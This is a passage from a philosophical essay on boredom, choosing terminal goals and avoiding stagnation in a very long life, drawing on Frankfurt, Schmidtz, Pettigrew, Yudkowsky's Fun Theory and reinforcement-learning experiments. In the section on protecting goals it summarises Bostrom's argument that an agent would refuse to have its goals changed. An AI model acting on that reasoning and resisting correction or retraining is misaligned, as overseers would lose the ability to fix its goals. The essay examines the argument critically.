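The best aspiration level depended on the world. When food stayed in one place, 0.9 worked best. When the agent had to find its way back after every meal, 0.05 worked best, and even the most successful agents averaged only about 0.06 a step. An aspiration that was too high made every square look bad, so the agent couldn't learn a good route. One that was too low made the agent complacent. With an aspiration of −0.1, for example, an empty square gives a signal of 0.1, so the agent will probably keep returning to it and never discover the food. If we follow Dubey and colleagues in treating the signal as a rough measure of happiness, this agent is happy but has stagnated, while the agents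 with the highest scores were moderately unhappy.

These results suggest that a simple learner needs a push to explore, but the push doesn't have to be dissatisfaction or anything like boredom. Dubey and colleagues note that their plain agent had no other encouragement to explore, such as optimistic initial estimates, which would have worked just as well. With an aspiration of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 0.9 from every reward lowers the value of an endless future by 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. An agent that receives the full reward but starts by estimating every action to be worth 90 will therefore make the same choices as the dissatisfied agent that starts from zero.

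Researchers have also begun to study what language-model agents do when nobody gives them a task. In 2025 the computer scientist Stefan Szeider ran agents based on six models in a continuous loop, with a memory of what they had done. Some set themselves long projects, some investigated their own thinking, and others wrote about their own nature. Their choices depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same kind of thing in every run. In the same year, Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they usually turned to consciousness and then to expressions of gratitude and spiritual language. The agents kept producing text, but many converged on a narrow range of activity, and they may have chosen their projects because their training text describes similar ones. Their behaviour is therefore poor evidence about whether they have anything like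 boredom.

### Getting bored with a goal

Boredom may also be a reason to change goals, not just methods. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people need final ends to avoid boredom, because without them nothing they did would seem important. According to Knowt's *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, a summary of a book by Cheshire Calhoun, Frankfurt also recognised that pursuing a valued end can be dull if the work is routine. Elijah Millgram replied that the ends themselves can become boring. In his view, people may stay engaged because they can change their ends when they discover new sources of interest.

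Suppose a woman has wanted to master the violin since she was twenty. If she gets bored with scales, she can practise something else, but if she gets bored with the violin itself, Millgram would treat her boredom as a sign that she should look for a different end. An agent whose utility function counted only its skill at the violin would instead treat its boredom as a fault to repair, because giving up the violin would score badly by that function.

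Millgram's advice therefore makes sense only for someone who has a reason to change her ends that doesn't come from those ends alone. For example, she might want her life as a whole to be absorbing, and boredom would then be a tool for achieving that. Elpidorou (2017) similarly argues in *The good of boredom* that boredom can promote well-being by helping people build or rebuild a meaningful life.

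But boredom can be misleading. Visitors to O'Brien's museum exhibit predicted that a second visit would be dull, and they were wrong. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that some people are often bored because they set their expectations too high or misjudge how rewarding an activity is. If such a person dropped every terminal goal that bored her, she might abandon many worth keeping.

Yudkowsky would also say that people shouldn't tire of some goals, such as caring about conscious beings. A father who is bored with reading the same bedtime story can choose another book, but few people would advise him to turn his attention elsewhere if he got bored with his children.

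Boredom can lead a person to change goals only if she could come to care about something else. Williams thought that Elina Makropulos had nothing left to care about after 300 years, so boredom would not have saved her even if it were a perfectly reliable signal.

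## How to choose a terminal goal for a long future

Someone who gets bored with a terminal goal may have to choose another, and it isn't obvious that she can have reasons for the choice. She might buy flour because she wants to make pizza, but a terminal goal serves no further goal that could give her a reason to adopt it.

### Whether anyone can have reasons for a terminal goal

David Hume argued in 1739 that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not be unreasonable. Bertrand Russell held that reason has "nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends" (quoted in Schmidtz 2008, *Choosing Ends*). If they are right, someone choosing a terminal goal can reason about how to get pleasure or knowledge, but not about which to want.

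Schmidtz thinks ordinary reasoning about means is enough to answer them. He imagines Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She settles on surgery and in time comes to value being a surgeon for its own sake. She had a reason to adopt this goal, because adopting it achieved a goal she already had. Schmidtz calls a goal of acquiring goals a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery.

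Schmidtz argues that Kate can choose surgery in order to have a career and still want to be a surgeon for its own sake, because her reason for choosing a goal can differ from her reason for pursuing it. If she operated only for prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But her wish to settle on a career disappears as soon as she has settled on one, and she still wants to be a surgeon. Similarly, a scholar might cultivate a love of writing to help her get a job, and still love writing after she retires.

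This partly answers Gorman's objection to the immortal who studies beetles only to have something to live for. She could start studying beetles for that reason and later come to care about them for their own sake. Schmidtz shows only that this is possible. He agrees that nobody becomes devoted to something by an act of will, and Gorman doubts that people can grow into just any interest.

Kate's wish for a career also needs an explanation. Schmidtz traces such wishes to a general goal of finding things to live for, and traces that goal to the desire to survive, which most people simply have. These goals support each other, because having things to live for makes a person more likely to survive and gives her reasons to survive beyond instinct. Schmidtz compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, and thinks a desire to avoid boredom could serve equally well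 as the starting point.

The circle gives a person a reason to have some terminal goal, but not a reason to choose any particular one. Rawls's mathematician, for example, has something to live for as long as he cares about counting blades of grass.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that no one can choose goals from a neutral starting point. Something is important only if it makes an important difference, so to judge what is important, we would already need to know which differences are important. He thinks this regress stops only at something a person already cares about. She must therefore find out what she cares about before she can ask what she should care about.

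Frankfurt accepts that the man who would destroy the world to save his finger makes no mistake in logic. He thinks the man is irrational in another sense, because he is willing to do something the rest of us could never bring ourselves to do. This describes our horror well, but it doesn't refute Hume, because a community of such men could call us irrational on the same grounds.

Frankfurt thinks people can't help caring about some things, including staying alive, having contact with others and avoiding endless boredom. He therefore thinks Williams had it backwards in claiming that people go on living because they have projects. They usually want projects because they intend to go on living and would prefer not to be bored. If he is right, an immortal who had finished all her projects might still want to live, and would look for new ones. She might not find any, so Williams's worry about boredom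 would remain.

Frankfurt also thinks terminal goals are useful to have, although people don't pursue them for their usefulness. Someone who wanted everything for the sake of something else would be busy all her life but never feel that she had achieved anything. Wanting something for its own sake isn't enough either, since a person may idly want to flick away a crumb and not mind if the desire vanishes. If she cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it.

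In *Idleness, Usefulness and Self-Constitution*, O'Connor (2013) objects that Frankfurt and others assume without good reason that a life needs steady commitments. An idle person drifts pleasantly from one thing to the next, and her experiences are still her own even though they contribute to no project. O'Connor cites a passage in Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* that describes the Olympian gods as idle, happy and never bored.

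O'Connor gives us reason to doubt that a life without commitments must be empty, though he doesn't recommend idleness. The idler also has modest terminal goals, since she may enjoy lying in the sun for its own sake. But if drifting stops being pleasant after a few centuries, she has no commitment to make her look for anything else.

### Comparing possible goals

Schmidtz suggests comparing goals by how much they would give a person to live for. A goal can do badly by this standard even if it satisfies the person completely. For example, a chess grandmaster may become so devoted to chess that he can no longer care about anything else. He is content, but he might have had more to live for, and if he ever tires of chess, he will have nothing left that he cares about.

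Schmidtz is cautious about this case, because narrow devotion sometimes works out. The mathematician Paul Erdős had no family, job or home, but he published about 1,500 papers and lived to 83. An immortal with the same devotion would take a bigger risk, since she would have far longer to tire of mathematics.

Bob's goal of being high on drugs for its own sake is easier to judge. Being high makes him worse at pursuing any goal and less inclined to care about one. It also stops other people from depending on him, and Schmidtz thinks being depended on is one of the main things that make people feel their efforts matter. The woman with the pleasure button has the same problem, even though the button does her no physical harm.

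A goal's difficulty also matters. People who build model ships want the finished ships, but they would lose interest if each took only a moment to assemble. But a goal can be too big. Schmidtz thinks coaching a children's football team might give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger, if the larger task only overwhelmed her.

In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt imagines a person who could do a great deal of good by pressing a button. He thinks a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity. He may be right about which life is more meaningful, but that doesn't settle what the person should do. If each press cured a thousand people, she would have a strong reason to press the button and look for meaning in her free time.

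Henry Richardson's *Rational Deliberation of Ends* develops an idea from Aristotle, that a person can reason about a terminal goal by making it more specific in whatever way best fits her other goals. If the woman wants to be a good friend and also loves music, she might decide that friendship, for her, includes playing in a quartet. This method works only for someone with several goals, so it can't help Yudkowsky's paperclip-maker, which has only one.

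Sometimes a person will find no decisive reason for one goal over another. Schmidtz says she should pick one and hope to grow into it, just as someone choosing between equally good cars must eventually buy one. He argues that indecision eventually does more harm than a slightly worse choice. This argument is weaker for an immortal, since another year of indecision takes up a much smaller share of her life. She might therefore put off choosing a goal forever, as the owner of EverBetter Wine puts off drinking it.

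### Continual progress

Thomas Hobbes thought no final goal could leave a living person with nothing more to want. In *Leviathan* (1651) he describes happiness as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another". In his lecture *The Praxeological Case for an Ultimate End*, the philosopher Roderick Long takes Hobbes to argue that anyone who is still acting can't yet have achieved an ultimate goal. Long replies that people also act to keep something going. A woman enjoying a conversation, for example, says something else because she wants it to continue, not because she is dissatisfied with it.

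Hobbes was describing people more than advising them. He thought they seek more and more power partly out of fear, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. A person who became completely secure would lose this reason to make progress.

In *Principles of Nature and Grace* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that happiness should consist in perpetual progress towards new pleasures and new perfections, because complete enjoyment would leave nothing to desire and make the mind dull. Like Aquinas, he relied on the idea that God is infinite and nobody can know him completely. But he thought that blessed souls can always progress further, whereas Aquinas thought that they see God in one unchanging act.

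Progress can run out if its object is finite. Suppose a musician's skill is 40 on a scale that stops at 100. Her net gain can't exceed 60 points. If she gains a point a year, she reaches 100 in 60 years. If she instead closes half the remaining gap every century, she never reaches 100, but her gains eventually become too small for anyone to notice.

A scale with no maximum creates a different difficulty. A violinist who improved by 1 per cent a year would be about 21,000 times as good after 1,000 years, and it is hard to say what that would mean. She could improve more slowly, which would require patience with tiny gains, or keep moving on to new instruments, which would require an endless supply of interesting ones.

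The total also doesn't depend on when the gains come. If she doesn't discount the future and cares only about how far she eventually gets, she loses nothing by starting next century. Counting the years in which she improves would give her a reason to start now, but it would favour slow progress, as a similar rule did in the maze.

People may not experience progress as an improvement. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the book would no longer meet them, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it. An agent that wants always to be pleased with its progress may therefore better achieve that goal by making no progress.

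### Several goals and ongoing activities

A person can also pursue several goals and value each further gain in any one of them less than the last. Suppose the woman has nine free hours a day for music, friends and beetles, and the value of each is the square root of the hours she gives it. Nine hours of music are worth 3, while three hours of each are worth 3 × √3, or about 5.2, so she will divide her time equally. But the calculation is the same every day, so she will keep the same schedule forever.

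She would behave differently if the value of each pursuit depended on all the hours she had ever given it. After 10,000 hours of music, another hour would add only about 0.005, while the first hour of something new would add 1, so she would have a strong reason to look for new pursuits. A terminal goal of this kind discourages repetition much more than one whose returns recover overnight, but it helps her only if the world contains new pursuits she can care about.

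Having several goals also protects her if she loses interest in one. Suppose each goal has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost every century. A single goal then has a 35 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and the chance that at least one of three lasts that long is 72 per cent. The chance that any of the three lasts 5,000 years is only 1.5 per cent. A few goals can delay Williams's outcome for a long time, but to avoid it she must keep replacing the ones she loses. Schmidtz's general goal of finding things to live for would give her a reason to do so. Unlike Kate's wish for a career, this goal can remain after each success, because a person usually has room for a little more to live for.

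She shouldn't adopt as many goals as possible, though. Schmidtz warns that someone with too many projects races from one to the next and does none of them wholeheartedly.

Diminishing returns can also stop the wine's owner from waiting for ever, but only if she discounts the future. Suppose the wine improves by 6 per cent a year and her discount factor is 0.95. If her enjoyment is proportional to the wine's quality, she always does better by waiting. If her enjoyment is the square root of its quality, each year of waiting multiplies the discounted value by √1.06 × 0.95, or about 0.98, so she should drink it now. If she doesn't discount, even the square root keeps growing, so she keeps waiting.

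Ongoing activities, such as spending time with friends, are less vulnerable to postponement, because they are worth doing today and each day without them is a loss. An agent that added up its shortfall, as Ramsey's nation does, would count that loss, but one that compared only infinite totals would not, since an endless friendship that starts a century late still lasts forever.

Setiya recommends such activities because no achievement completes them, and Long's reply to Hobbes applies best to them. But they don't ensure variety. A woman who loves going for walks may take the same path every day for 1,000 years. Whether this counts against her goal depends on whether she still enjoys the path and has other things in her life.

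### Fun Theory as a set of design principles

Yudkowsky's "Fun Theory" tries to describe a future in which people with no unmet needs would still enjoy living. According to LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, its goal is to preserve curiosity and the love of learning while preventing the boredom that very intelligent minds might suffer if they exhausted every challenge. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the theory into advice for imagining a world worth living in.

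The first piece of advice is to imagine a typical day for someone already used to utopia. A poor and exhausted peasant will be delighted to hear that she never has to work again, but she may be less pleased two months later. Yudkowsky would replace drudgery with better challenges rather than remove all effort, since making a video game easier doesn't always make it more fun.

Several of the laws concern the pace of change. People need new experiences at least as fast as they learn to see through the old ones. They should get smarter fast enough to make sense of their past experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb the new intelligence. Each person's life should keep getting better in ways she can look forward to without knowing exactly what they will be.

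Under other laws, people should make their own music and plan their own futures, and vastly superior minds should stay out of their way. Telling people a truth they could have discovered may spoil it for them. Actions should also have lasting consequences, because playing one great video game after another doesn't make a life story. A commenter objected that players could carry lessons and conversations from one game to the next. This seems right, and it suggests that a life story depends on whether anything accumulates, not on whether the world is virtual.

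Yudkowsky also warns against surrounding people with dangerous temptations, such as an extremely addictive drug, because they would have to resist every time. A longer life makes a lapse more likely. Suppose a woman has a one-in-a-million chance of giving in on any day. Over 80 years, her risk is about 3 per cent, but over 10,000 years it is 97 per cent. If giving in means pressing the button for the rest of time, she will almost certainly end up doing that unless she puts the button out of reach.

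These laws deal with repetition more directly than the other proposals, because they explicitly require novelty and challenge. But they aren't a utility function, so a person couldn't use them to decide, for example, how much friendship to give up for a new challenge, or what to do when faster learning makes her world boring. Yudkowsky admits that he leaves readers to work out how to satisfy all the laws together. The laws also depend on human tastes, so they would give a paperclip-maker no reason to stop making paperclips.

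One of the laws is to consider changing people's surroundings before changing their minds, and to prefer small mental changes to large ones. Even if an immortal followed this advice, her goals could still change by themselves.

### Why an agent might protect its present goals

Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any agent has a reason to keep its terminal goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate pi, and it can produce a million digits a day for 1,000 days. Someone offers to change its goal to making paperclips, starting tomorrow. The machine judges the offer by its current goal, so it counts the change as a loss of 999 million digits. It would refuse even if it knew it would be far better at making paperclips.

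Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or change its goals because other agents want it to. It might drop part of its utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was ever likely to be worth. It might also have goals about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate. In all these cases, the agent changes its goals because its existing goals give it a reason to.

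People often let their goals change without any such reason. Bostrom suggests this may be because we don't know exactly what our terminal goals are, so we want our beliefs about them to improve as we learn more about ourselves. But sometimes people knowingly change the goals themselves. For example, someone not especially fond of children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake.

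### Choosing for selves with different values

Pettigrew thinks a person in this position should consider more than her present values. He spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that he might come to value time with the child above things that then mattered more to him. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision, but the other selves' values should count too, because future selves will live with the result and past selves may have made sacrifices that benefit the present one.

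In a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Burri explains Pettigrew's method for making decisions when a person's values may change. The person takes a weighted sum of the utilities that their different selves give each outcome, then chooses the option with the highest expected value. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation suits her present values better. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

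Suppose all her selves would give conservation 10, because that job wouldn't change her values. Her present self gives the police 4, and her later self would give it 11. If her present self has weight w, the police job is worth

4w + 11(1 − w) = 11 − 7w.

This is more than 10 only if w is below 1/7. The choice therefore depends on how much weight she gives her present self.

In a very long life, weighting all of a person's selves equally would give the present self almost no influence. Suppose the woman with the pleasure button gives an ordinary life 10 and a life of pressing the button 0. If she started pressing it, her values would change, and 99 later selves would each give the button 11. With 100 selves, the button is worth 0.99 × 11 = 10.89, more than the 10 for an ordinary life, so under this rule she should press it. The rule would favor any goal that made later selves enthusiastic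 enough about it, however empty it seemed beforehand.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to that of the present self. This would protect her from the button, but it has the same drawback as discounting. If a self's weight fell by 1 per cent for each year of distance, a self 1,000 years away would count for about 1/23,000 as much as her present self.

Burri objects that Pettigrew's theory leaves the weights we give our present and future selves too open to guide a decision. In one example, Fernando can commit part of his pension to charity, but expects that after he retires he would prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should act on his present values because they are closer to him. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning she should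 choose the portraits, but Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later, more generous self. Pettigrew's theory allows this but doesn't require it.

A person can't settle which terminal goal to choose by asking whether she will be glad afterwards. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses a worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about judging a nudge by whether people later approve of it. Sometimes people approve only because the nudge changed their values, and the woman with the button would approve for the same reason.

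### Fixing a bad goal or losing a good one

Protecting a goal is wise if the goal is good and disastrous if it isn't. Suppose an immortal has a 70 per cent chance of having a good goal now. If she fixes it for ever, that remains her chance of having a good goal in any later century. If she leaves it open, suppose that each century a bad goal has a 10 per cent chance of improving into a good one, and a good goal has a 2 per cent chance of turning bad. Her chance g of having a good goal then settles where losses and corrections balance:

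0.02g = 0.1(1 − g), so g = 0.1/0.12 ≈ 0.83.

She does better in the long run by leaving her goal open. If good goals turned bad as often as bad ones improved, g would fall to 0.5 and she should lock in the goal she has. So openness helps only if her way of changing goals corrects more mistakes than it introduces. That may depend on keeping honest records and listening to people who disagree with her.

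Revision is also the safer choice when the expected results are equal. If she fixed a goal that had an 83 per cent chance of being good, she would have a 17 per cent chance of keeping a bad one forever. If she kept revising, she would almost certainly spend about 83 per cent of her centuries with a good goal.

This calculation fails if she can end up with a goal she will never give up. Once she presses the button, she never wants to stop, so she has no chance to correct her mistake. If her chance of pressing it each century never shrinks, she will eventually press it, however small that chance is. An agent that wants to keep its goals open must therefore protect its ability to change them, much as Bostrom's agent protects the goals themselves.

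Similar questions arise for whole societies. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a future could look wonderful and still miss most of the value it might have had, because it may have to get many things right at once. For example, if a future's value is the product of ten factors and each is at 90 per cent of its best level, the future achieves only about 35 per cent of its possible value. In a companion essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that decisions made this century could fix a society's values for a very long time, partly because advanced AI could enforce them indefinitely. If both arguments are right, a society should be slow to fix even a goal that seems excellent. An immortal has the same reason for caution, although the essays are about civilisations.

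All this assumes that a person can be mistaken about which goals are good. If "good" just means whatever she wants now, every change to her goals is a loss and she should resist it. Even if she can be mistaken, she may find it hard to tell whether a change has corrected her goals or only made them different. Yudkowsky thinks Benjamin Franklin would find some of today's world horrifying because it has improved since his time. A commenter asked how we know that Franklin's moral thinking wasn't better than ours. Each generation judges by its own values, so its approval of them is weak evidence that they are better.

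An agent can allow for revision by adopting the goal of finding out what is worth wanting and acting on the best answer so far. It can then change its mind about pleasure or knowledge without giving up its terminal goal, so Bostrom's argument gives it no reason to resist better evidence. The goal must include acting on the best answer so far because further reflection might always improve the answer, and an agent that waited for the final one would never act.

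### Testing the proposals

The table applies three tests to each proposal and to the two maximal goals. "Safe" means that the goal gives an agent a reason to avoid that form of stagnation. "At risk" means that an agent could easily fall into it while pursuing the goal well. "Depends" means that the outcome depends on the condition given. Bounded utility is missing because it is a way of measuring any of these goals, not a goal.

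| Terminal goal | Repetition | Indifference | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited pleasure | At risk: if the best pleasure never fades, the agent has no reason to try another. | Depends: once pleasure is at its maximum, all options tie unless some threaten it. | Depends: the agent may wait for ever if waiting keeps making the pleasure more intense. |
| Total knowledge | Depends: the agent explores while it has varied things to learn, but may end up refining one number. | At risk: when it can learn nothing more, no action is better than another. | Depends: without discounting, a limited stock of knowledge is worth as much later as now. |
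| Continual progress | Depends: the agent may keep improving one skill in the same way. | Depends: gains run out or become imperceptible if the skill has a maximum. | At risk: if only the total gain counts, starting later costs nothing. |
| Several goals with diminishing returns | Depends: the agent keeps one timetable if returns recover each day, but seeks new pursuits if they don't. | Safe, as long as at least one goal survives and more of it still adds value. | Depends: diminishing returns can end the waiting if the agent also discounts. |
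| Ongoing activities | At risk: the same activity can continue in the same way for ever. | Safe, as long as the agent still cares and has suitable things to do. | Safe, unless the agent compares only infinite totals: each day of delay is a day without the activity. |
| Fun Theory | Safe, as long as new challenges exist: it requires novelty that people can learn from. | Depends: challenges must keep pace with people's growing intelligence. | Safe: it judges a typical day, so people can't put off all the fun. |
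| A goal open to revision | Depends: the agent must keep looking for reasons to change, even when it is content. | Safe, if it can come to care about something new: losing one aim is a reason to look for another. | At risk: more reflection may always help, so the agent must act on its best answer so far. |
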